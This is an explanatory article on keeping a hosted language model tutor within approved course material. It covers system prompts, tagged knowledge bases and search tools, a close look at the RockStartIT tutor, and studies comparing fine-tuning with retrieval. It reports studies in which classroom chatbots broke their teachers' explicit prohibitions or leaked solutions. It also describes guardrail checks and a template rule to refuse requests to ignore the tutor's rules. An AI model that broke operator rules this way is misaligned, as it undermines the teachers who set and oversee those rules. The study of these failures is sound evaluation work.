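# Restricting a hosted language model to approved course material with tool calls and a tagged knowledge base

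## What it means to restrict a model to course material

A language model is a computer program that replies to text with text, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers pay to use it over the internet. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A school that uses a hosted model cannot inspect its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, and cannot freely change them. Teachers who use a hosted model as a tutor often want it to answer only from approved material, meaning the course texts, tasks, hints and solutions they have cleared for that purpose.

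Instructors commonly want a classroom chatbot to stick to course material. In *Bespoke Bots*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked ten university instructors in science and engineering to rank ten ways of customising one. Six put course material in the top tier and four in the middle, making it the only category that nobody ranked low. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) made sticking to course material a formal requirement for a Python tutor at an Austrian university. The tutor had to explain only the concepts, methods and terminology that the course had explicitly covered, and reject requests for anything else.

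### Answers that do not fit the course

Built-in knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. It is enough to answer many questions on public subjects. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, O'Regan and Kokaram (2026) describe a tutor they built for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin and supplied with the lecture material. In informal tests, they often found ChatGPT's answers as good as the tutor's. The tutor did better on facts private to the course, such as the date of the third quiz, and on some very recent specialist information. For example, ChatGPT lacked the updated commands for FFmpeg, a video-processing program the students needed for their assignments, but the course material included them.

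Gaps in a model's knowledge are only part of the problem, and for a school subject probably the smaller part. If a beginner in a programming course asks how to check whether a number is even, any current model will answer correctly. It may suggest dividing by two and looking at the remainder, which in Python is `n % 2 == 0`, or it may suggest `n & 1`, which reads the last binary digit. Both work, but the second will baffle a pupil who hasn't learned about binary numbers.

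*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) provides some evidence of this mismatch. The researchers showed beginners at two American colleges model-written code that used list comprehensions, a Python notation for building a list in one line. Only 9 of 24 students at Oberlin and 20 of 33 at Wellesley said it resembled code they would write themselves. Today's models are much stronger, but that does not solve the problem, because a stronger model can produce code using even more methods that the students haven't been taught.

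Notation causes the same kind of trouble. Hou and colleagues interviewed an instructor who also develops chatbots for his university. He recalled a physics lecturer who used an unusual symbol for a quantity in a course and was annoyed when even a custom chatbot used a different one.

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, collected similar complaints in Punjab, Pakistan, where they interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student. A computer science teacher generated a twelve-question test and found that three or four of the questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal stopped teachers from using ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed book. A physics teacher warned of explanations that went far deeper than the syllabus. These recollections don't show how often such problems occur, but they do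 show that a fluent, defensible answer can still be the wrong one to give in a course that ends in an examination on one textbook.

A model can also hallucinate, which means producing a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Answers to questions about the course itself are prone to this. If a pupil asks which worksheet covers even numbers, a model that has never had access to the worksheets may still confidently give a worksheet number.

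### The parts of the system

The operator, here the school, can give the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation starts. A tutor's system prompt might tell the model to use only the course material, to write for 14-year-olds and to withhold solutions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the system prompt as one part of the model's input, alongside the conversation so far and the student's latest question. All of these reach the model as text, so an instruction in the system prompt can influence the reply but cannot enforce a restriction.

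The approved material is kept in a searchable store called a knowledge base. Software splits each file into chunks of text, which may be a paragraph or a page long, and a search returns chunks rather than whole files. Retrieval means finding the relevant chunks and placing them in the model's input before it answers.

A tag is a label, such as "module 3", "hint" or "solution", that describes a piece of material. The model reads a tag written as a heading along with the rest of the text, and may or may not act on it. If the tag is instead an attribute that the search software can read, the school can set an attribute filter, a rule that excludes every piece whose tags do not match, so that those pieces never reach the model.

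A model can only produce text, so it can't search anything by itself. It searches through a tool call, also known as a function call, in which the model produces a structured request and software outside the model carries it out. According to OpenAI's documentation for its own models, the operator describes the available tools to the model in advance. By default, the model determines whether to call one, but a setting can force a call.

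Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as sample dialogues between a tutor and a pupil. This changes the model's weights, whereas the system prompt, knowledge base, tags and search tool do not.

Suppose a student types "How do I check whether a number is even?", a question that matches an exercise in the RockStartIT tutor. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes this programming assistant for secondary schools, which is built in a similar way. The school's application sends the question to the hosted model, together with the system prompt and a description of the search tool. The model returns a tool call to search for, say, "check even number". Software runs the search and, if the school has set an attribute filter, leaves out every chunk tagged "solution". The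 search returns two chunks: a hint to remember the modulo operator `%`, which gives the remainder of a division, and an explanation that even numbers leave no remainder when divided by two. The application adds both chunks to the conversation and sends it all to the model again. The model then writes the reply that the student sees, perhaps asking what remainder 6 leaves when divided by 2, and then what remainder 7 leaves.

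In this exchange, the model writes only the search request and the reply. Ordinary software that follows fixed rules does everything in between. That software runs on the provider's computers if the school uses a ready-made search tool such as OpenAI's *File search*, or on the school's server if it uses its own tool.

Looking things up before answering is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but authors disagree about whether the term covers searches that the model itself requests. Weber distinguishes RAG in the narrow sense, where software searches on the user's question and the model plays no part in retrieval, from "agentic" RAG, where the model calls the search as a tool. The survey *SoK* (2026) also counts retrieval by tool call as an extension of RAG. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes model-directed search as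 something that "moves beyond RAG", and Happe and colleagues distinguish their tutor from "general RAG". Groher and colleagues built their tutor on the same OpenAI interface, with a searchable store of course documents, but call it RAG.

The disagreement is about how broadly to define retrieval-augmented generation. In the ordinary sense, the term includes a tutor that retrieves passages through a search tool and answers from them. The narrow sense covers only systems that search automatically. The practical difference is that a model with a search tool may answer without using it.

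### Three meanings of "restricted"

A teacher who asks for a restricted tutor could mean a limit on what the model can look up, what it says, or what it knows. People easily confuse these limits because they all seem to produce the same result when a tutor works well.

Software can enforce a limit on what the model looks up. If the search tool covers only the knowledge base and the operator has connected no other tool, the model cannot fetch a web page or another course's notes. CourseChat, a tutor at the University of Lethbridge's business school, depends on this limit. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes six course offerings that share the same software, with course collections and module filters that determine which material may support a reply. CourseChat runs its model on campus, but such filters work the same way with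 a hosted model.

This guarantee only keeps other material out of the search results. It does not make the model search or stop a student from pasting text from a web page into the chat. It also depends on accurate labels, since a filter will pass a solution that somebody has tagged as a hint. And as Shapiro and Lindemann stress, controlling the evidence a model receives does not make its answer correct, since a reply can cite the right textbook passage and misread it.

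Most teachers want to limit what the model says. They want faithful answers, in which the retrieved passages support every claim about the course. They also want the tutor to decline outside questions, which the approved material does not cover, without making false refusals, in which it declines a question that the material does answer. The usual method is to put instructions in the system prompt, but the evidence is fairly clear that a system prompt influences behaviour and does not guarantee it.

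In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 real conversations between users, most of them students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had configured with written instructions. In 149 of the conversations (16.6%), the bot did something its instructions explicitly forbade. Incorrect content was less common, at 10.1%. The 16.6% covers prohibitions of every kind, including bans on writing a student's essay, so it is not the rate at which bots stray from course material. A language model did most of the labelling, after agreeing well with human coders on a sample of 45 conversations. Even with generous allowance for labelling errors, the written instructions fell far short of enforcing the teachers' prohibitions.

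Better instructions do help. Liu and colleagues then tested ten of the bots with 200 college students, half of whom used a version with extra instructions at every turn and a stored list of what the teacher expected learners to do. Breaches of explicit prohibitions fell from 12.1% of conversations to 5.0%, and incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. Giving away answers too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 students in each group, that rise could be chance, but it could also mean that reducing one fault increases another.

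A smaller study found something similar. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle-school teachers about an hour to explore a chatbot builder and to set up and test their own bots. The bots' replies were in line with the teachers' written rules in 70.4% of cases and with the stated purpose in 59.3%. These were workshop trials rather than lessons, and some of the misses may come from vague instructions as much as from models not following them, though a school would have both problems.

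An operator can add a check after the model writes its reply. Weber describes "guardrail agents", separate model-based components that examine another component's output and block or alter it. Software can enforce the block by withholding any reply that fails the check. However, a language model still determines whether a reply fails, and it can be wrong, so the check makes unwanted answers rarer but doesn't rule them out.

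The tools, filters, instructions and checks do not change what the model knows. OpenAI accurately describes its file search as a way to "augment" a model's "inherent knowledge", since the approved material is added to everything the model learned in training. Fine-tuning does change the model's weights, but adding course examples is not the same as removing the rest of what the model learned.

Suppose the student with the even-number question asks whether there is another way to do it, and the course teaches only the remainder method. The search is still limited to course material and returns the same two chunks as before, but the model can reply with `n & 1` because it learned that method in training. An instruction to use only the retrieved passages makes this reply less likely. If the model follows the instruction, the student sees only the method taught in class, although the instruction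 doesn't remove the other method from the model.

Claims about particular systems often shift between these meanings. Groher and colleagues write that semantic retrieval, which is search by meaning, ensures that their tutor's responses derive exclusively from authorised course documents. Retrieval can ensure that it supplies only authorised documents, but not that the response derives from them. In their survey, 39 students largely agreed that the answers were consistent with the course content, which is encouraging, but a consistent answer could still come from the model's built-in knowledge. If a tutor tells a student to use `n % 2`, nobody can tell from the reply whether the model took it from the retrieved passage or already knew it. The two sources would lead to different answers only on questions where the course and the model's built-in knowledge disagree, or which the course does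 not cover.

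## The RockStartIT tutor, a system built this way

Happe and colleagues built the RockStartIT tutor, the source of the even-number exercise, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany for RockStartIT, a programme of online computing courses for school pupils. It is a useful case because they published the full system prompt and made strong claims for the design. The tutor serves a course called "Rettet die Bienen!" ("Save the bees!"), in which pupils make websites, analyse data on bee flights and query databases with SQL as they investigate why bee colonies collapse.

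The team wanted a tutor for 14- to 16-year-olds that stayed within the course and gave hints instead of solutions. They also wanted to avoid fine-tuning a model or running their own search system.

### How the team built it

A pupil types a question into a web page without logging in. A program on the team's server passes it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and sends back the reply. The pupil sees the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so no software can check the whole text before the pupil starts reading.

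The team accessed the model through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that let their program use OpenAI's service. Developers could save a model, a system prompt and a set of tools together as an "assistant". OpenAI also stored each conversation as a "thread", so the tutor could refer back to a pupil's earlier questions.

The approved material is a set of Markdown files, one for each module. Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks, such as two hash signs before a heading. The team tagged the material in each file by sorting it under headings for tasks, hints, explanations, solutions, motivation and misconceptions. In the even-number exercise, the finished function is under "Solutions (do not show)", and the reminder about the modulo operator is under "Hints". The paper gives this example in English, but the real files are in German. The team uploaded the files to OpenAI's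 file search.

The system prompt is only about 140 words long. It contains the course name, the pupils' age and a request for concise, encouraging answers in German. Three instructions restrict what the tutor may say. It should "ALWAYS and only use the Information in the Knowledgebase", answer only questions relevant to the course, and never directly give a solution from the part of the files headed "Antworten" (answers), offering tips and guiding questions instead. The prompt has no instruction for relevant questions that the files don't answer.

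### From question to reply

Happe and colleagues describe three steps between a pupil's question and the tutor's reply:

1. The system classifies the question, for example as a request for clarification, a request for help with a task or an exploration of a concept.
2. It filters the material by tag and retrieves the matching pieces.
3. It builds a reply to suit the type of question. For a task, it begins with hints, gives more help only when the pupil needs it and withholds the solution. For a concept, it explains first and then offers an analogy.

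Happe and colleagues illustrate this in the April 2026 conference version of their paper with a diagram of a conversation about bees. A pupil asks how to analyse data on a bee population. An arrow labelled "Search @hint" leads to the knowledge base, and the tutor suggests a scatter plot. The pupil then asks whether a single hive with no bees is a case of colony collapse disorder. This time the arrow is labelled "Search @misconception", and the tutor explains that the term refers to several unexplained collapses.

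The published prompt doesn't match the diagram, which suggests that software looks up material by tag. The prompt contains no instruction to classify questions, no search commands and no rule about trying hints before explanations. The only heading it mentions is "Antworten". The team doesn't describe a separate program that classifies questions, and writes that it achieved the tutor's behaviour "entirely through prompt engineering". The three steps therefore look more like a description of how the team wanted the model to behave than of software.

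### What the search tool could do

According to OpenAI's documentation, file search in the Assistants interface by default cut each file into chunks of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, with half of each chunk repeated in the next. A token is a word or part of a word. The tool turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The model determined when to call the tool. The software then reworded the query, searched by both meaning and keyword, ranked the results and gave the model up to 20 chunks.

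In the same documentation, OpenAI said that file search did not yet support attribute filters, which it called metadata filtering. The tool therefore couldn't have excluded material by tag, which the second step requires.

The tags most likely worked instead as text that the model read, though this is an inference, since the authors don't describe the search in this detail. If the model put the word "hint" in its query, the keyword search may have ranked chunks containing the heading "Hints" higher. The tool would not have filtered out a chunk that contained a solution, so the model would have received it with the rest. Only the heading and the system prompt would have discouraged the model from passing it on.

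The even-number exercise shows how easily this could happen. Its six sections total a few dozen words, so at the default settings they would fit in a single chunk. A search that found the hint would also have retrieved `return n % 2 == 0`. In a longer module, a chunk might begin partway through a solution and lack the heading that marks it as one. The team may have changed the default chunk size, but the prompt's wording suggests they expected the model to receive solutions, because it can only recognise an answer from the "Antworten" part if it has received that part.

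Happe and colleagues contrast their tutor with "general RAG", which they associate with looser control. In *From Prompting to Architecting*, a later essay about the project, the team goes further and writes that the tutor does not rely on complex retrieval pipelines or embeddings. That is true of the code the team had to write, but the tutor also relied on file search, a retrieval pipeline that uses embeddings and that OpenAI ran for them.

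Leaving the search to OpenAI made the tutor much easier to build, and a school with little technical support could copy the approach. But the search can still fail, for instance by missing the right passage, and a teacher who believes there is no retrieval step has no reason to check for that.

### What thirteen people thought of it

Six teachers or trainee teachers and seven learners evaluated the tutor. The learners were university students with a mean age of 23.7, much older than the pupils the team had in mind, though most had never programmed. All 13 participants used the tutor on their own devices for 30 to 45 minutes, asking whatever they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

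The questionnaire followed the Technology Acceptance Model, a common framework for studying whether people will adopt a technology. The model covers how useful people find the technology, how easy they find it to use and whether they intend to use it. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for some of these statements, with the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied, in brackets.

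| Statement | All 13 | Teachers (6) | Learners (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor is easy to use overall | 4.62 (0.51) | 4.50 (0.55) | 4.71 (0.49) |
| It responded reliably to my inputs | 4.08 (1.12) | 4.50 (0.55) | 3.71 (1.38) |
| It does what I want without issues | 3.77 (1.24) | 3.67 (1.37) | 3.86 (1.22) |
| I find it useful | 3.69 (1.38) | 4.00 (1.27) | 3.43 (1.51) |
| It helped me understand the topics more easily | 3.69 (1.11) | 3.67 (1.03) | 3.71 (1.25) |
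| It can meaningfully support learners with tasks | 3.69 (1.49) | 4.00 (1.27) | 3.43 (1.71) |
| If I had access to it, I predict I would use it | 3.62 (1.26) | 3.50 (1.38) | 3.71 (1.25) |
| It can be a useful addition to my teaching materials | not asked | 4.50 (0.55) | not asked |

People found the tutor easy to use. They were less sure that it was useful, and they disagreed with one another. The seven learners' answers on whether it can support learners with tasks varied so much that at least one must have disagreed strongly while others agreed strongly. Happe and colleagues write that most items scored above 4 among learners, but their figures show this for only four of the twelve statements that learners rated, all about ease of use.

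The written comments help explain the mixed ratings. Some learners found the answers too generic or too cautious, and some were frustrated when the tutor refused to give a solution. The authors regard the caution as part of the design, which is reasonable for a tutor meant to make pupils think. Other complaints are harder to explain as deliberate design choices. Participants noticed that the tutor barely tracked where they were in the lesson, and one wrote that it was sometimes unclear what information the tutor had. Teachers wanted ways to steer or narrow its focus themselves.

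The authors acknowledge most of the study's limits: the sample was small and the wrong age, each person used an early prototype only once, and the prototype was not yet part of the RockStartIT platform. They also collected no usage data, such as conversation logs.

### The claim about hallucinations

The missing logs matter most for the paper's strongest claim, made in both versions, that restricting the model to the knowledge base through tool calls "eliminates hallucinations". Elsewhere, the April version says more cautiously that repeated changes to the prompt "reduced" hallucination, wordiness and over-answering. The paper gives no figures for either claim.

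The questionnaire measured acceptance, and none of its statements covered whether the tutor's answers were correct. The closest was the one about responding reliably, but the seven learners, most of them new to programming, were in a poor position to notice a confident mistake. The team did not count wrong answers, leaked solutions, replies that went beyond the course or false refusals. They write that the tutor never drifted off topic, but without logs this claim can only rest on people's impressions. The participants explored freely, and the team reports no systematic attempt to draw the tutor off topic or get a solution out of it.

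One participant found the tutor especially helpful for "obtaining additional information". The questionnaire can't show whether that information came from the course files or from GPT-4o's built-in knowledge, because a satisfied user would rate both the same.

How often the tutor kept to the course is unknown, but the team could have checked. OpenAI stored the messages in each thread, and the Assistants interface could return the chunks that the search had supplied for a reply. Comparing even a hundred replies with those chunks would have given a rough rate of unsupported claims. The study does show that a small group of adults mostly accepted the tutor.

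### The longer prompt template

*From Prompting to Architecting* includes a prompt template that is much longer than the published prompt and fills some obvious gaps in it. The template has blanks for the tutor's name, the course and the language. When the course material doesn't contain an answer, the tutor should say so and send the student back to the relevant chapter or to the instructor. When a student asks it to ignore its rules, it should politely refuse. The template also explains what each kind of section is for, so that the model doesn't treat a hint as a full explanation or give the answer to an assignment.

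Some of the other rules are less practical. The template tells the model to consult an overview file first, choose the most relevant chapter and answer only from that chapter. The team notes that this is an order of reasoning, not a literal search through files. But with a tool like file search, the model receives only the chunks the search ranks highest, which may come from several chapters and may not include the overview. To follow the rule, it would have to ignore relevant text already in its input. The template also forbids the model to hallucinate, but this is of limited use because a model can't reliably tell when it is hallucinating.

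It is unclear whether anyone in the evaluation used this version. According to the essay, the template describes the system prompt of the tutor in the study. But Happe and colleagues printed the short prompt in the paper and called it the final one. The two prompts differ too much for the 13 people's ratings to count as evidence for the template.

The essay says that the structure of the knowledge base produces a system that cannot invent facts or give away solutions, but adds in brackets "at least not so frequently". The qualified claim is probably more accurate, since the model receives the solutions and is instructed to withhold them. The team doesn't report how often solutions are revealed, so a school that copies the template should expect some to be and would have to measure how many.

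### Rebuilding the tutor after the Assistants shutdown

A school can no longer run the tutor as published because OpenAI shut down the Assistants interface on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ*. OpenAI had announced the shutdown in August 2025, according to its *Deprecations*, four months before the paper appeared in December. The replacement, the Responses API, also offers file search.

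The course files carry over unchanged, and apparently so does the vector store, OpenAI's name for the searchable store it makes from uploaded files. A developer whose help bot had stopped working the day before reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, that the bot's vector store was untouched and readable. But every attempt to fetch the bot's instructions returned an error, and nobody had kept a copy of them after a former colleague typed them into OpenAI's website years earlier.

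The text of a system prompt therefore carries over only if somebody saved it. One participant in an earlier forum discussion, *Assistants API beta deprecation*, advised copying the instructions and vector store identifiers before the deadline. For the RockStartIT tutor, the published paper serves as a backup.

The saved assistant itself must be replaced. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* recommends turning each assistant into a "prompt object", another kind of saved configuration, but warns that OpenAI is retiring these too. They were scheduled to end on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* now advises developers to keep the prompt in their application's own code. This suits a school better anyway, since teachers and developers can review changes, return to an earlier wording and keep the instructions when a service closes.

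The team would also have to rewrite the server code that sends questions and collects replies. The new interface replaces threads with "conversations", and OpenAI provides no automatic way to move old threads, although its guide includes a sample script. Losing old chats probably matters little for a tutor without logins. The web page that pupils see can stay largely as it is.

The model also needs replacing, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends switching to a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. The team developed their prompt by trial and error with GPT-4o, and the limits on solutions and outside questions depend on how the model responds to that wording. A newer model may follow the prompt more closely or interpret it differently, so even an unchanged prompt needs to be tested again. OpenAI recommends running typical requests through both models and comparing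 the results before switching.

The new interface also lets the team turn the tags into real filters, because OpenAI now supports filtering the results by each file's attributes. However, an attribute applies to a whole file, and each RockStartIT file contains both hints and solutions. The team would have to put the solutions in separate files before a filter could keep them from the model.

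## Whether to fine-tune the model instead

Happe and colleagues wanted to avoid fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers more reliably than what it knows, so it is a poor replacement for a knowledge base, even though training a model on the course might seem to remove the need for a search tool and instructions to keep to the material. It can give a tutor the manner of a particular course, and one instructor clearly preferred the result. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning to new customers.

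### What the training changes

The training data is usually a file of questions, each paired with the answer the school wants the model to give. For each pair, the training software measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), LoRA reduces the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality.

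Suppose a school trains a model on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from a programming course. If every answer is short and ends with a guiding question, the training reinforces that habit 1,000 times. Perhaps only one pair mentions that worksheet 4 covers even numbers. The model was also already able to write short answers and guiding questions, so it only has to do so more often, whereas the fact about worksheet 4 is new to it.

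Even a fact the model learns may stay tied to the wording of the training example. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier research in which training a model on "A is B" did not teach it that B is A. A tutor trained on "Worksheet 4 covers even numbers" might therefore be unable to say which worksheet covers even numbers. The same summary reports that models generalise better from facts in their input than from facts in their fine-tuning data.

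Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what new facts do to a model. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

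accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training examples)

By this formula, a model that has fully learned a set of known facts answers about 44% of the test questions correctly, compared with 29% for a model that has fully learned a set of unknown ones. Stopping training early prevented most of the harm, but the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

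Fine-tuning on new facts can also make the model worse at questions it used to answer well. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after long training on unknown facts alone. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a later study, describes one likely cause, which is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A tutor that has learned the answer "worksheet 4" might start giving it to questions about other worksheets.

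A school can't use any of this to delete `n & 1` from a model, because the losses are a side effect and nobody chooses what the model forgets. Training it to give a different answer doesn't reliably remove the old one either. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) trained GPT-4o on a change in American medical guidance that raised the age for routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV from 60 to 75. The model gave 75 when they repeated the training question, but when they asked what to recommend for a healthy woman of 72, it advised vaccination and gave the age as 60.

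### Tests on facts that the models had not seen

Early comparisons favoured retrieval. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three small models on 910 new multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that were too recent to be in their training data. The models received Wikipedia text about the events through either retrieval or further training. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of the questions correctly without help, 50.4% after the further training and 87.5% with retrieval. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage as well raised the fine-tuned score only to 58.8%. Retrieval also did best with the other two models.

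Ovadia and colleagues trained on plain text, whereas a school would more likely use questions and answers. Wu and colleagues tested that format on OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. The OpenAI models answered the training questions almost perfectly but differed widely when the questions were reworded. GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the reworded questions about recent news correctly, while the larger GPT-4o answered only 56%. For questions about invented people, the figures were 89% and 19%. Google's Gemini 1.5 models learned almost none of the new facts.

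Even GPT-4o mini had trouble using what it had learned. Training it on people's weights only slightly improved its answers about whether someone weighed more than 150 pounds, and didn't improve its answers about which of two people was heavier. The models also overlooked dates. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103°F, and gave the same figure for 8 September 2025, which it had no way of knowing. A tutor trained on last year's quiz dates could easily give them as this year's. These models date from 2024, and the team mostly used the services' default settings, so newer models or better settings might improve the results.

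A later comparison seems at first to reverse the result. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion weights on questions about events in 2024. Training on plain text again did little, with scores of 32% to 39%. Retrieval reached 65% to 75%, and training on questions with answers reached 81% to 88%.

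But the models that scored highest picked from four options instead of writing answers. The team added a component to make that choice, trained it on questions that one language model had written about the events, and tested it on questions that another had written about the same events. The training may have taught facts, but it may also have taught what a correct option tends to look like. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can mix the two. The models with retrieval had no such training. A student's question to a tutor doesn't come with four options, so this result is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would produce correct explanations.

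*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a more serious challenge to retrieval. The team had a large model generate up to 700 million tokens of questions, answers and rewritten passages about a collection of stories, roughly 400 times the length of the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on this text, answered 67.0% of reading-comprehension questions correctly, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval, or less than two percentage points. A refined version gained 4.4%. With older ways of generating training text, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval, however much text the team used.

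Fine-tuning can therefore match retrieval on facts, given enough training text. But for a course of 100,000 tokens, 400 times the length would be 40 million tokens. No teacher could read that much, so the tutor would learn mostly from text that nobody had approved. The best results came from combining the two methods. Across the models and subjects that Han and colleagues tested, trained models with retrieval did 9.1% better on average than untrained models with retrieval.

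### Tutors trained on a university course

*Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors* (Kahl, Löffler and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning for a robotics course at the University of Münster. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,791 question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the slides. For the test, three students wrote 478 questions and answers about two lectures whose topics the researchers had kept out of the training data. The test could therefore show whether the model had learned the course's way of answering, but not whether it had learned the facts in those lectures.

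Fine-tuning brought Llama's wording much closer to the students' answers. Its score for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.17 to 0.39 once the team had cut off stray text after the answers. GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 0.43. Part of Llama's gain came from shorter answers, which score higher on such measures. But when GPT-3.5 rated how similar the answers were to the students', fine-tuning lowered Llama's score from 78 to 59. GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 90, though it was rating its own answers.

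The fine-tuned model had also learned to cite slides. When asked about the moves a robot can make when planning a path, it cited slide 52 of the localisation slides, while the reference answer cites three slides from a different set. The model had no access to the slides, so it generated the citation like the rest of its text. Two teaching assistants still rated about two-thirds of its text as proven, though they may have credited some citations that only looked right.

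Adding retrieval after fine-tuning worked badly. The training examples had contained no retrieved passages, and scores with retrieval peaked after about 4,000 training steps, then dropped sharply. In one example from late in training, the model printed part of its own instructions instead of an answer. Kahl and colleagues suggest including retrieved passages in the training examples, but they had not yet tried this.

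Fine-tuning did better in a tutor designed to combine it with retrieval. In *AI University*, Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues (2025) built this tutor for a graduate engineering course on the finite element method, a way of solving equations approximately by computer. GPT-4o wrote 4,648 question-and-answer pairs from the textbook, lecture transcripts and coding assignments, and the team used most of them to fine-tune a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion weights. In the finished tutor, this model drafts an answer. A DeepSeek model then compares the draft with retrieved course passages, improves or replaces it, and adds references.

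The paper's best-known figure is that the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original Llama model on 86% of test cases, meaning that its answer was closer to the reference answer. The team measured this on 465 held-back pairs, using embeddings to compare the meaning of the answers. The figure doesn't show how often the model answered correctly, since an answer can come close by using the right terms and still contain a mistake. GPT-4o had also written the reference answers by the same procedure as the training answers, which favoured a model trained to write like them.

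Other results in the paper fit the view that the training mainly changed style. When GPT-4o judged wording and structure, it preferred the fine-tuned model in 43% of cases and the original in 8%. When it judged accuracy and completeness, the figures were 43% and 27%. Four of the authors also rated answers that the models gave to 80 student questions without retrieval. They found 52% of the fine-tuned model's answers sufficient, compared with 92.5% of GPT-5's.

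GPT-5's answers were correct but often relied on methods that students on the course wouldn't have met. Shojaei and colleagues then compared two versions of their tutor, one in which the fine-tuned model wrote the drafts and one in which GPT-5 did. Both versions used the same retrieved passages and the same DeepSeek model to finish the answer. The four researchers found the two versions equally good on 70% of questions. But the course instructor, who also judged how well the answers matched the course, preferred the version with the fine-tuned model on 74% and the GPT-5 version on 10%.

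This is good evidence that fine-tuning can help with the `n & 1` problem, where an answer is correct but doesn't suit the course. However, the evidence comes from one instructor and one course, and the comparison wasn't really blind because the raters could tell the versions apart by their style. The team also didn't test whether a few sample answers in the system prompt would have brought GPT-5 just as close to the course. A school with a hosted model should try that first, because it takes an afternoon, while fine-tuning requires a training project.

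Other course projects combine fine-tuning with retrieval, but the evidence for them is weaker. Rao, Renji and Lipizzi (2025) built a tutor for a data science course that first searches the instructor's past emails to students and uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model only if it finds no match. Their comparison with ChatGPT was preliminary. *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with retrieval beat a model with neither, but this doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) recommends fine-tuning for a course's terminology and style, and retrieval for knowledge that students can trace to a source, which is roughly what these results support.

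### Training a model to refuse everything else

A school could also use fine-tuning to teach a model what to refuse. The training file then includes outside questions, each paired with a refusal. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared this with a system prompt that told the model to answer only certain kinds of request. They also tried three other methods:

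- Preference training shows the model a good and a bad reply to each request and makes the good one more likely.
- Circuit breakers change the model's internal activity on outside requests so much that it can't produce its usual answer.
- A probe is a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity and determines whether to refuse.

The table shows how often Mistral 7B refused requests in two of their tests. In one, it was supposed to accept only language tasks, such as summarising and classifying text, and in the other, only maths and programming tasks. "Familiar" outside requests are of the kinds that the team used in training, and "new" ones are of other kinds. All the trained versions also had the system prompt.

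| Method | Language: allowed | Language: familiar outside | Language: new outside | Maths and code: allowed | Maths and code: familiar outside | Maths and code: new outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
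| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |

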